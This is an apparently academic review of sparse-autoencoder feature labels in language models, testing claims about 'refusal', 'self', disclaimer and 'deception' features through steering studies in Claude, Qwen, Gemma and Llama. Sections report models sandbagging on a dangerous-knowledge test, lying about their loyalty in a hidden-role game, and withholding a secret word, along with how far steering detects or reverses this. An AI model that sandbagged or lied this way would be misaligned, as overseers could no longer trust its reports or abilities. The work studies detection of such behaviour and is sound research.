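One could test what a refusal feature tracks by pasting the same refusal into the model's turn after two groups of harmless requests, those the model refuses on its own and those it answers. A feature that tracks refusal text, or the fact that the assistant character has refused, should fire equally in both groups. A feature that carries the model's own decision should fire more strongly after the requests it would have refused. The difference might last only a few tokens, because the pasted refusal may lead the model to start refusing the other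 requests too.

XSTest could supply both groups because its harmless questions contain similar alarming words. Phi-3 Mini refused 21.6% of them, which would be 54 of 250 if O'Brien and colleagues used the full set. Qwen3-4B refused only eight, too few for a useful comparison.

Even a feature that passed this test might cause the refusal instead of representing it. To check whether later computation uses the feature as information, a researcher could increase it slightly while the model answers a harmless request for a recipe, then ask the model whether it declined. If the model gives the recipe but reports that it declined, the feature affects the report without causing a refusal. That would suggest that the feature represents refusal, although it might represent what the assistant did as a character. If the model withholds the recipe and correctly reports that it declined, the feature may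 only help cause refusals.

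## Features labelled "self" and "AI self-disclaimer"

Labels such as "self" and "AI self-disclaimer" are broader than refusal labels because they identify who is speaking. A self-disclaimer is a stock phrase like "As an AI, I don't have feelings". Chat models often use such phrases, and so do robots in films and novels. A feature that fires on them could therefore be about AI in general, a way of talking, the assistant as a character, or the network that is running.

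### Asking Claude 3 Sonnet about itself

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues looked for features relating to what they called Claude 3 Sonnet's representation of self. They started with the chat format, in which each turn opens with "Human:" or "Assistant:". Several features fired on a wide variety of prompts in this format:

| Label | Some top-activating contexts |
|---|---|
| Dialogue speakers / assistants | An interview; lines spoken by a game character, a host and a secretary |
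| Chat bots | People asking Alexa whether it is happy or loves them; a bot called Olivia |
| Dialogue | An exchange about laundry detergent pods; a candidate who says nothing for 15 seconds |

None of these passages is about Claude. The researchers trained the dictionary on the chat model's activations, but used text with no conversations in the chat format. The labels therefore describe what the features respond to in other people's dialogues.

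One feature, for dialogue and the idea of assistants, fired especially reliably on the chat format. When the researchers set it to minus two times its maximum activation, Claude dropped its assistant persona and answered more like a human. This suggests the feature helps produce the persona, which fits the character reading. But the feature's natural activation never goes below zero, so the experiment went well beyond switching it off.

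Templeton and colleagues then asked Claude a series of questions about itself and listed the most active features, leaving out any that also fired on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness, moral agency, emotions, entrapment, and ghosts or spirits. The researchers labelled one of them as references to a robot or AI with gendered pronouns like "she" or "his", and another as statements that machines lack human qualities such as consciousness.

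They concluded that Claude's representation of its assistant persona draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphized. They also cautioned that an active feature for dangerous AI doesn't mean the model has malicious goals, and that one for consciousness doesn't mean it is conscious. Claude might use a feature for emotions to say that it has none. They wrote that it remains unclear how the model uses these features.

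The weather question is a good control for the chat format but not for the topic. A question about whether Alexa has feelings would have been a better comparison, because features for AI in general should fire on that too. The filter also removes any feature that is active whenever Claude answers a question, so it would probably remove a feature for "I am the one answering", if Claude had one. The experiment could therefore find what Claude associates with AI, but it was poorly suited to finding a representation of the running model.

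### Five features for coffee

Robots, chatbots and assistants are similar topics, so labels must be quite precise to distinguish their features. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how precise labels are while trying to reproduce the main kinds of result from the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. They used Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. They worked mostly with coffee, where anyone can check the results, and didn't look for features about the self.

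The basic results held up. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on English, German and Japanese text about coffee, and fired more strongly on sentences closer to the topic. Steering with it changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

But the same layer had five features with labels about coffee. The researchers wrote a list of ten terms to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee, and measured how strongly each feature fired on each list. If the labels distinguished the features, each feature should have fired more strongly on its own list than the other four did. Only two of the five features did so.

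Features with the same label could also respond to different things. Three features in different layers were labelled "references to coffee", but the one in layer 29 fired on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers subtracted it while Llama was completing a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin. A feature labelled "self" could similarly fire on the letters "self", including in "selfish".

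Another feature had a label about climate change but fired on nearly 97% of tokens. This kind of error matters for self-referential labels because a feature that represents something always true of the running model would also be active almost everywhere. A labelling model given only the passages where the feature fired most strongly would name it after whatever those passages happened to have in common.

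Steering was unreliable too. A tennis feature changed the favourite sport Llama named from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at a strength of 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at a strength of 5 but hot tea at 6.

Ronge and colleagues say they picked these examples by hand, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often. They recommend paying less attention to what a feature represents and more to what happens when someone manipulates it. The tennis and tea examples are a problem for that advice too, because what happens depends on how strongly the feature is manipulated.

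### A disclaimer feature at five strengths

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) tests labels with a grid of steering experiments. The rows are three interventions: steering along one feature's direction, along several features' directions together, and along a random direction. The columns are steering strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The usual check of a label steers with one feature at one strength, so it fills in only one cell of the grid.

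Their main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from Alibaba. They asked it 20 introspective questions, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones about things like recipes and car repair. About 82% of the introspective answers contained at least one of eight nouns, including "consciousness", "existence" and "meaning". These nouns almost never appeared in the practical answers. The researchers scored each SAE feature by how closely it followed this vocabulary:

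$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{without}} + d_{\text{practical}}}{2}$$

Both terms start from the feature's average activation on introspective answers with the nouns. The first subtracts its average on introspective answers without them, and the second subtracts its average on practical answers. The researchers standardised each difference against the same difference for all the other features, so a high score means a feature stands out from the rest of the dictionary. This search finds features that are associated with philosophical words, but it doesn't test for disclaimers or for anything about the model itself.

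One of the 50 highest-scoring features received the label "AI self-disclaimer". The answers that activated it most tended to open with "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". To test the label, the researchers scaled the feature's direction to length 1, multiplied it by a range of strengths, and added it to Qwen's activations at every token. At each strength, they asked Qwen eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 answers to each. For comparison, Qwen's own activation vectors had an average length of about 1,577 in the prompts and 840 in the answers.

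| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Broken answers, by the standard rules | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Variety of words, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Answers with varied wording and no recycled phrases | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Disclaimers became much rarer at +500, although strengthening a disclaimer feature should not reduce them. Qwen sometimes wrote in a contemplative voice instead, as in "I am deep in contemplation and introspection", and introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes how the feature behaves near its normal activation, but not what the same direction does farther from that level.

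Their count of disclaimers uses ten phrase patterns, such as "as an AI" and "language model". In the contemplative answer they quote, the speaker begins by denying being "self-reflective or self-considerate". A reader might well call that a disclaimer, but the patterns would probably not match it. Some of the fall in the count at +500 may therefore come from a change of wording rather than the loss of the disclaimer.

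### Telling a new voice from broken text

The standard rules counted no answers as damaged when the model was steered at +500. They flag an answer only if it is under 20 characters long, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains a run of at least 21 identical characters. They therefore don't flag an answer that repeats a whole sentence, such as "I ponder on the nature of self-examination", over and over.

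Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also measured the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number. A 200-word answer with 120 different words has a ratio of 0.60. They compared the average ratio for steered and unsteered answers to the same questions. They called an answer intact if its ratio was at least 0.60 and no sequence of five words appeared twice.

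Only 12 of the 96 answers were intact at +500. At +1000, none were, and the variety of words had fallen to 16% of normal. No answer at +1000 contained a disclaimer, but this is weak evidence about the feature because looping text has lost most other content too. The interesting part of the result depends on the few fluent answers at +500.

Two comparison features help show what a real change of voice would look like. The measure for both is the share of answers that contain a philosophical noun:

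| Feature | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Humans creating art" | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| "Metaphysical questions" | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |

Increasing the art feature brings more philosophical words, with only a slight drop at the end. The metaphysics feature's effect appears to reverse at +1000, but 88.9% of the answers at that setting are word loops or jumbled text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen count a reversal as a change of voice only if the text is still coherent where it happens. For the disclaimer feature, a minority of answers are coherent at the reversal.

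They had also planned to screen out broken text by measuring how surprising it was to the unsteered model, but this measure worked backwards. Looping text scored close to normal because repeated phrases are easy to predict, while the disclaimer feature's answers at +500 were 6.8 times as surprising as unsteered ones. A screen of 12,000 generated answers across all 50 top features flagged one apparent change of voice, which was actually words separated by commas. The researchers don't take this as evidence that such changes are rare, since Qwen was already repeating itself at the steering strengths that would have revealed them.

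### Was the label right to begin with?

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel the disclaimer feature without telling it whether the samples came from a steered model. In two independent runs on the four unsteered answers that activated the feature most, Claude described the feature as introspective self-reflection on personal thoughts and growth. It did not mention disclaimers in either run, although two of the four answers opened with one.

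This weakens the main finding more than the paper acknowledges. If the feature represents introspective talk, increasing it should produce a contemplative voice, as it did at +500. That result is surprising only under the original label, which a second labeller didn't reproduce. The disclaimers may have appeared only because Qwen usually begins its introspective answers with one.

Both runs on the steered answers produced the same label word for word, describing a contemplative framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic". The researchers say that only steering reveals this property. But the steered set included recipes and car repair, while the unsteered set contained only introspective answers, so the unsteered answers could not have shown the framing on other topics. The researchers also note that both sets came from the study's own prompts instead of a broad corpus.

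### From "I" to "we" in Gemma

The result in Gemma 2 2B is cleaner. A feature there had the label "AI self-disclaimer" plus comparison with humans, and the researchers tested it on three introspective prompts, with 36 answers at each strength:

| Strength | −400 | −200 | −100 | 0 | +200 | +400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 2.8% | 61.1% | 77.8% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 55.6% |
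| Answers mostly in "we" | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |

At −200, every answer used a collective voice, as in "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". The text was about as varied as normal and 88.9% of the answers were intact, so damage to the text can't explain the change.

Even so, all 36 answers at −200 used "we" and 22 of them also contained a disclaimer, so the "we" did not simply replace the disclaimer. Within the coherent range, disclaimers become rarer as the researchers subtract more of the feature, as expected from the label. They also become rarer at +400, but no answers were intact there.

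The label doesn't predict the change of pronoun. A feature for speaking as a single "I" would explain both that change and the fall in disclaimers, since most of the stock phrases are in the first person singular. This alternative label is my guess, and a test with other first-person text, such as a diary entry written by Gemma, would help to check it. If the guess is right, the feature is about grammar and has no special connection with AI.

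### Three features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen next subtracted the disclaimer feature together with two others from Qwen, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Adding three directions of length 1 makes a longer push than any one of them alone. If the cosine similarities between the pairs are $c_{12}$, $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$, the combined length is

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(c_{12} + c_{13} + c_{23})} = \sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

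At a strength of −500, the joint push therefore has a length of about 956, close to a single push of 1,000. The researchers compared it with single and random pushes of roughly that size. These changed the length and angle of Qwen's activation vectors by nearly the same amount as the joint push did.

The joint push had an odd effect on practical questions. A recipe for tomato soup kept its layout, but invented codes such as "Vc. 100+" filled the places where quantities and details belonged. The researchers wrote a detector for this placeholder text and ran it on all six of their test prompts:

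| Push | Strength | Placeholder text | Broken answers, by the standard rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, philosophy and wonder features together | −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% |
| Philosophy feature alone | −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% |
| 50 random directions | −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% |
| Five sets of three unrelated features | −500 | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% |

The difference from the random directions is too large to be chance, and it remains when only the recipe prompt is counted (4 of 12 against 2 of 400). If anything, the detector overcounts the random cases, because three of the six were ordinary abbreviations like "fiscal year (FY)". The difference from the philosophy feature alone is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

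However, the detector specifically matches codes like those in the joint condition, including "Vc." followed by a number. The researchers seem to have designed it around the failure they had already seen. On the general measure of broken text, the random directions did twice as badly as the joint push, and the unrelated features did worse still. So the experiment shows that this set of features causes a particular kind of damage, without showing that it causes more damage overall.

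Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen go further and say that the three features are jointly necessary for filling an answer with real content. I don't think the experiment shows this, because subtracting a large multiple of a direction is different from removing a feature. The philosophy feature's average activation was only about 12 higher on philosophical answers than on practical ones, while the joint push subtracted 500 along each direction. These scales are comparable only if the dictionary's directions have a length near 1. On a soup recipe, the three features have little activation to remove, so most of the push moves the vector into a region it would rarely or never normally reach. Removing the directions from the weights, as Ferrando and colleagues did with the unknown entity feature, would better test whether the model needs them to write recipes.

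The results in the other models support a weaker conclusion. In Gemma, pushing three features together broke 58.3% of the practical answers, compared with 1.7% for random pushes of the same size. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the researchers had a dictionary trained on the chat model itself, the figures were 20.8% and 0%. But pushing a single Llama feature equally hard broke 12.5%, which is not clearly different from the joint result. Feature directions can be much more disruptive than random ones, so random pushes of the same size may be too weak a control. Unrelated features that are active on the same prompts are a stricter control, and the Qwen experiment is stronger because it included some.

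All three models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the steering used the same six prompts. No humans rated the coherence of the answers. The study is a good reason to test labels at several steering strengths, but we can't infer from it how many labels would fail.

### Reading a personality score

In the Qwen experiments, a feature's effect didn't match its label. A feature can also very closely match a label about the model but have almost no effect. An independent developer described such a case on an online forum after fine-tuning Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, to follow numbers in its instructions. Each number set the strength of a personality trait, so a neuroticism value of 0.9 was supposed to make the model sound anxious.

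Several SAE features tracked the stated neuroticism value, with correlations of up to about 0.9, but they looked like ordinary features for numerals and measurements. Steering with them changed little or nothing, although the correlations alone would have made "the model's own neuroticism" a natural label. Steering with a direction made by contrasting anxious with calm text did change the personality that a separate judge saw in the answers. That direction's 32 largest SAE components included 11 of the features for anxious text and none of the number-tracking features.

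In 90 sampled answers, the stated neuroticism value had almost no correlation with the neuroticism in the answer (−0.015), so the fine-tuning had mostly failed to make the model follow the number. We therefore wouldn't expect features for the number to control the model's personality either. The case still shows that a feature can track a description of the model without tracking the model itself. This may not be true in general, because when the developer repeated the comparison for refusal, the two sides shared 13 of their top 32 features.

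### What "self" may name

The Claude 3 Sonnet results fit **AI as a topic** best. When a person asked Claude about itself, one feature that fired was for referring to a robot as "she", which is about somebody else. That makes sense if the model learned about AI mostly in the third person. In samples from Pythia base models, *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found third-person references to AI in 29% of all continuations. The speaker described itself as an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations from the 410-million-parameter model, and all 62 were accidental. Across the base-model samples, 74% of first-person descriptions came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot. Chat training shifted the ratio of first-person to third-person references by a factor of thirty. Pythia's training data predates current chatbots, so newer base models may have learned from more first-person AI text on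 the web.

The disclaimer features in Qwen and Gemma most likely represent a manner of speaking, which researchers can easily mistake for a state of the model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that one candidate reasoning feature detected the word "I" in planning phrases such as "I need to" and "I should", and classed it as a confound. A feature like this would fire on nearly every answer in which a chat model talks about itself, and also on text in which a person explains how to plan a database.

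The best evidence for **the assistant as a character** comes from *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which compared several speakers produced by the same network. Gemma 3 4B answered as its usual assistant, played four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and wrote stories. The study labelled features by how steering them changed the output. Steering some features brought the assistant back in the middle of a role, so the model began to comment on how it would play the part instead of playing it. Steering another made the characters keep asking whether they could help.

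At the two later layers that Danilov and colleagues examined, the features that induced the assistant were active for the assistant and, less strongly, for the roles. They were inactive in the stories, even though characters in stories also say "I". This counts against the features marking the first person. It also counts against their representing the running model, since the same network was running in all three settings. There were only five such features at one layer and two at the other, so the pattern needs confirmation.

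Danilov and colleagues also discarded every feature that was about equally common in all the settings. That made sense for a study of what distinguishes speakers, but it would also remove a feature for the running model, as the weather question could have done with Claude. SAE training may keep such a feature from being learned in the first place. The decoder adds the constant vector $b$ to every reconstruction, so information that is the same at every token needs no feature of its own. A dictionary is therefore unlikely to have a feature for the fact that the network is running. If it has features about the running model, they should track something that changes from token to token, such as whether the network has an answer.

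## "Deception" features and reports of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used SAE features to study whether chat models are honest when they deny having experiences. They chose features with labels about deception and role-play in the chat model Llama 3.3 70B. Llama claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials when they subtracted these features and in 16% when they added them.

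Berg and colleagues suggest that models may be role-playing when they deny experience rather than when they claim it, though they don't conclude that Llama is conscious. Their suggestion depends heavily on the feature labels, because subtracting a feature makes a model more honest only if the feature is related to the model's own honesty.

### Focusing on focus

The researchers began with seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose activations they couldn't see. At the start of each trial, they told the model to set up a "self-referential feedback loop" by focusing on "any focus itself". They didn't mention consciousness in this instruction, and they told the model not to drift into "abstract, third-person explanations". After the model wrote a continuation, they asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Another language model then classified the answer.

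For comparison, they used three control prompts. One asked for a history of the Roman Empire, one asked for ideas about consciousness, and the third was just the question, with no opening instruction. Six of the seven models reported an experience in 66% to 100% of trials after the focus prompt, and in at most 2% after any control prompt. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported an experience every time even without an opening instruction.

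The researchers call what the prompt asks for "self-referential processing." They acknowledge that a transformer still computes each token in a single forward pass, and that they haven't shown the prompt creates a loop inside the model.

### Steering six features

For the SAE experiment, the researchers switched to Llama because Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a labelled dictionary for it. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging*, an online post about Goodfire's dictionary for the same model, reports that the company trained it on layer 50 of the chat model, using chatbot conversations. Training on the chat model avoids the usual mismatch between a base model's dictionary and a chat model's behaviour, but the labels still come from automated interpretation.

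The six features that Berg and colleagues plotted individually include these five:

- "Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions"
- "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona"
- "Tactical deception and misdirection methods"
- "Acts of deception and dishonesty"
- "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature"

These labels describe different kinds of things. "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" describes a topic, which could be that of a spy novel. The label about the assistant describes a state of the speaker, and the label about concealing artificial nature describes an instruction in the prompt.

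After Llama responded to the focus prompt, the researchers asked it "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told it to answer honestly, directly and authentically. They steered one feature at a time at strengths from −0.6 to +0.6, with ten random seeds at each strength. For all six features, Llama almost always answered yes when they subtracted the feature and did so much less often when they added it.

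They also steered two to four randomly chosen features together in each trial, setting them all either between −0.6 and −0.4 or between +0.4 and +0.6. With 50 trials in each direction, the reported rates correspond to 48 claims of consciousness with the features subtracted and 8 with them added. This difference is too large to be due to chance. With the features subtracted, typical replies were short, such as "Yes. I am here. Now." With the features added, Llama wrote longer denials, saying it was a program.

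The researchers repeated the steering after each of the three control prompts, with 20 trials in each direction, and Llama never reported an experience. They also steered Llama while it answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A language model classified 44% of the answers as truthful with the features subtracted and 20% with them added. Subtracting the features produced a higher share of truthful answers in 28 of the 29 categories that the researchers could compare.

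### From the labels to the denials

The argument that the denials may be a performance has several steps, and most of them need the labels to be true of Llama's own honesty:

| Step | Evidence | Does it rely on the labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the features leads to more claims of consciousness than adding them | 96% against 16% | No |
| The features represent deception and role-play | The labels | Yes, as descriptions of what activates the features |
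| They control whether Llama itself deceives | TruthfulQA | Yes, as descriptions of Llama's own honesty |
| Subtracting them makes Llama more honest than usual | None without an unsteered comparison | Yes, in the same way |
| They are active when Llama denies experience without steering | None | Yes, in the same way |
| Llama's ordinary denials are a performance | Follows only if the earlier steps hold | Yes, in the same way |

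The difference between 96% and 16% doesn't depend on what the features are called. It shows that these directions affect the answer, which is compatible with any of the four readings. Concluding that the features track Llama's own honesty requires more evidence, because a feature that fires on descriptions of liars may not fire when the model lies.

The argument has trouble explaining the results after the control prompts, where neither subtracting nor adding the features turned any of Llama's denials into claims of experience. If Llama's ordinary denials are a performance that these features produce, subtracting the features should have turned some denials into claims. If the denials are instead honest, because no self-referential state is present, adding features that make Llama dishonest should have produced some false claims, since adding them apparently produced many false answers on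 TruthfulQA.

Twenty trials can't rule out a small effect, and strong training to deny consciousness could hide a larger one. But if that training can keep the model answering no whether the features are turned up or down, the features don't maintain its ordinary denials. The argument applies at most to denials that follow the focus prompt.

Even an honest claim could be mistaken. A sincere report of a ghost is evidence of a ghost only if a ghost helped cause the report.

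### Missing comparisons

Berg and colleagues don't report how active the features are when Llama denies experience without steering. Measuring this would be the simplest test of the idea that the denials are deceptive. If the features are inactive during an ordinary denial, deception can't be causing the denial through those features. If they are active, we would still need to check whether they are equally active when Llama truthfully denies having a passport.

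The paper also gives no unsteered TruthfulQA score, so readers can't tell whether subtracting the features helped. If Llama normally gets 30% right, subtracting them improved its accuracy. If it normally gets 60% right, both subtracting and adding them reduced its accuracy, and adding them reduced it more. Berg and colleagues write that suppressing the features "increased" factual accuracy, but they showed only that accuracy was higher when they subtracted the features than when they added them.

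The scoring could also confuse damaged answers with deceptive ones. The judge received the question and Llama's answer but no reference answer, and it had to label every answer "truthful" or "deceptive", even if the answer was evasive or garbled.

The third gap is the lack of a matched random control. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with random features, or with unrelated features that are active on the same prompts. Such controls can considerably change how a result is interpreted. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) steered the closely related Llama 3.1 70B away from deception in scenarios where it had made something up. Directions derived from deception made 96.6% or 86.2% of these answers honest, depending on the direction, while random directions of the same size made 35% honest.

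Part of that 35% may be ordinary variation. Luikham selected scenarios where the model had deceived once, so a fresh answer might have been honest without any steering. A change from deceptive to honest answers is weak evidence about a feature until someone has measured how often steering other features produces the same change.

In Berg and colleagues' experiment, opposite pushes have opposite effects, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. But pushing both ways along a random direction could also produce different answers. Testing random features would show how often pushes of this size produce yes one way and no the other after the focus prompt, where Llama may not strongly favor either answer.

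### Talk of pretence

One rival explanation is that the features represent the concept of deception or pretence, regardless of who is pretending. Some of Llama's replies with the features added fit this explanation well. In one, it called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in another it called its words "a fabrication of awareness".

These replies are about pretence. If steering adds that concept to an answer about consciousness, the answer would naturally describe the consciousness as fake. Llama would then deny being conscious more often without being any less honest, so the text reading would predict an effect in the same direction as the paper found.

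Berg and colleagues answer this kind of objection with their TruthfulQA result. They say the features could belong to a general axis of honesty, because the features affected answers about law, health, economics and many other subjects. This is better evidence than another question about consciousness would be, but TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true, and a model can give a false answer because it has learned a common myth, with no intention to mislead. Adding a concept of falsehood or trickery while the model answers a question designed around a myth might well make the model repeat the myth.

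To tell honesty from accuracy, researchers would need questions that Llama has been shown to answer correctly when it has no reason to lie. They could then give it a reason to lie and see whether subtracting the features restores the correct answer. Other studies have come closer to this test, and their results cast doubt on the labels.

### Staying in the exercise

The features might also affect the voice in which Llama answers. Before it is asked the question, Llama has been writing about focus and presence, under an instruction not to step back and explain. The answer "Yes. I am here. Now." continues that exercise, whereas a paragraph about algorithms returns to its usual assistant voice.

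On this character interpretation, subtracting the features keeps Llama in the meditative voice, and adding them brings back a machine's voice. This would also explain why steering had no effect after the control prompts, because those prompts had not produced a meditative voice.

Berg and colleagues reply that if Llama's claims of consciousness were role-play, adding role-play features should produce more of them. The opposite happened, which counts against the simplest version of the role-play explanation. But the reply assumes that adding these features makes Llama itself role-play more, and whether the labels are good evidence of that is the point in question. For example, the label of the feature for instructions to conceal an artificial nature suggests that adding it should make Llama hide that it is a machine, but Llama insisted that it was one.

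A second reply comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers asked each of the seven closed models to describe its current state in five adjectives and compared the answers as vectors. The average cosine similarity between answers was 0.657 after the focus prompt, 0.628 after the Roman history prompt, and lower after the other two. Berg and colleagues argue that independently trained models would not converge like this if each were only playing a part.

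The shared prompt seems a simpler explanation for the similar answers. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Focused, Present, Recursive, Self-referential, Disciplined", and every word except "Recursive" repeats or closely echoes one in the prompt. The Roman history prompts also produced similar answers across models, and that similarity doesn't suggest a shared inner state.

The researchers also raise the possibility, which their feature experiment can't exclude, that a model imitates human descriptions of experience without representing the imitation as role-play. Deception and role-play features then wouldn't detect the imitation, and subtracting them wouldn't remove it. So even if the labels were perfect, claims of experience that remained after the subtraction could still be imitation.

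### A shift towards yes

Every claim of consciousness in the steering experiment was also a "yes" answer. If subtracting the features makes Llama more agreeable, it will claim consciousness more often, just as it might say yes to unrelated questions. Berg and colleagues have a good partial answer to this objection, since a general shift towards yes should also have appeared after the control prompts.

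But it might not have been visible there. The usual scale for measuring shifts in a yes-or-no answer is log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the rate. On that scale, 96% is 3.18 and 16% is −1.66. If steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount in each direction, that amount is 2.42, and the unsteered rate would be about 68%.

Suppose that after a control prompt, the unsteered chance of yes is 1 in 2,000. The same push multiplies the odds by about 11, which raises the chance to 0.6%. There would still be about an 89% chance of seeing no yes in twenty trials. A push that nearly decides the answer after one prompt can therefore have no visible effect after another.

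The 1 in 2,000 figure is invented, and a preference for yes wouldn't explain the TruthfulQA result. But researchers could easily check for such a preference by asking Llama other questions after the focus prompt. They could ask whether it is in Paris, or whether it is free of subjective experience, so that denying experience requires a yes. Experiments on concept injection use control questions for the same reason.

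### A general loosening of training

Developers often train chat models to deny consciousness, using people's ratings of the models' answers. Subtracting the features could simply weaken the effects of that training. Berg and colleagues tested this by steering Llama on other kinds of content that such training discourages. A language model rated the replies from 1 to 5, with 20 trials for each kind:

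| Content | Features added | Features subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 2.05 | 1.00 |
| Political bias | 1.90 | 1.35 |
| Self-harm | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Sexual | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Violent | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Subtracting the features didn't make Llama produce any of this content, which is evidence against a general weakening of its training. However, most scores are at the minimum, where a modest weakening would not show. Llama could also have learned to deny consciousness through a different mechanism from the one that stops it writing violent stories.

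Adding the features, however, doubled the toxicity rating and raised the political bias rating. The features therefore affect more than reports of experience and factual accuracy, which is another reason to doubt that "honesty" fully describes them. Berg and colleagues concede that they can't rule out partial unlearning of the trained denials of experience.

### Lies that the features don't control

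If deception features represent a model's own lying, steering them should affect its lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. The model is told that it secretly leads one side and must win. The other players then demand to know its loyalty. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

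The researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B through Goodfire's interface, using features whose labels mention deception. One was labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", as was one of the features Berg and colleagues used. Llama kept lying about which side it was on when this feature was set to −1 or +1, both outside the range used in the consciousness experiment. None of the more than 100 deception-related features they tried prevented the lie. The researchers could, however, stop Llama from mentioning bananas by steering a banana feature, as its label predicts.

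DeLeeuw and colleagues also looked at feature activations in Gemma. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy activated reliably. The two deception labels were therefore a poor guide to when Gemma was lying. The same comparison is missing for Llama's denials of consciousness.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call their study preliminary. They don't give trial counts for the steering tests, and the instruction to play ruthlessly may be too strong for one feature to overcome. Lying is also part of the game, so a model could be following the rules more than deceiving anyone. Still, if a feature has no visible effect on an outright lie, it is weak evidence that some other answer is untruthful.

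*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* gives a less negative result. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can. A prompt made Llama 3.3 70B sandbag on a multiple-choice test about dangerous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. The post then measured how much of the lost accuracy steering restored:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}$$

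A steered accuracy of 37.1%, for example, gives a recovery of 0.5. One feature was labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", which closely describes sandbagging. Some features with labels of this kind restored more accuracy than unrelated features, but no more than features for expertise or truthfulness. A feature for Japanese emoticons also helped, though the reason is unclear. The post calls the results ambiguous and says steering may only have added noise, which was enough to restore hidden abilities in earlier work.

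### When both signs do the same thing

The argument from Llama's claims assumes that strengthening a "deception" feature makes the model more deceptive and weakening it makes the model more honest. Two studies from 2026 suggest that features with such labels often don't work that way.

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it the word must stay hidden, and then asked for it. They counted the answer as deceptive if the model withheld the word. Subtracting their ten most frequent "deception" features made the model reveal the word every time. Adding the same features turned 21% of the revealing answers into withholding ones, as expected, but also turned 50% of the withholding answers into revealing ones.

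Keeping a secret on request isn't much like lying. The two most influential features had labels about secrets and obscuring information, so they could represent secrecy as a topic. Lim and colleagues had also selected features by whether steering flipped an answer, so the success of the subtraction is partly a result of how the features were chosen. The failure in the other direction is more informative because the selection made it less likely.

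Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, steered Llama 3.3 70B, the same model used in the consciousness experiment. Berg is the first author of both papers. The steered features concerned the "Dark Triad" of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers chose three features by searching the labels and another three by comparing activations on answers written in a ruthless persona and in a kind one. Llama then filled in a personality questionnaire and rated what it would do in short scenarios, with higher scores for darker answers. It also judged whether harmful acts were acceptable in dilemmas where the harm brought either a small or a large benefit.

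| Steering | Questionnaire (1–5) | Scenarios (1–5) | Harm accepted for little benefit | Harm accepted for large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Features chosen by label, +0.4 | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Features chosen by comparison, +0.4 | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Features chosen by comparison, −0.4 | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |

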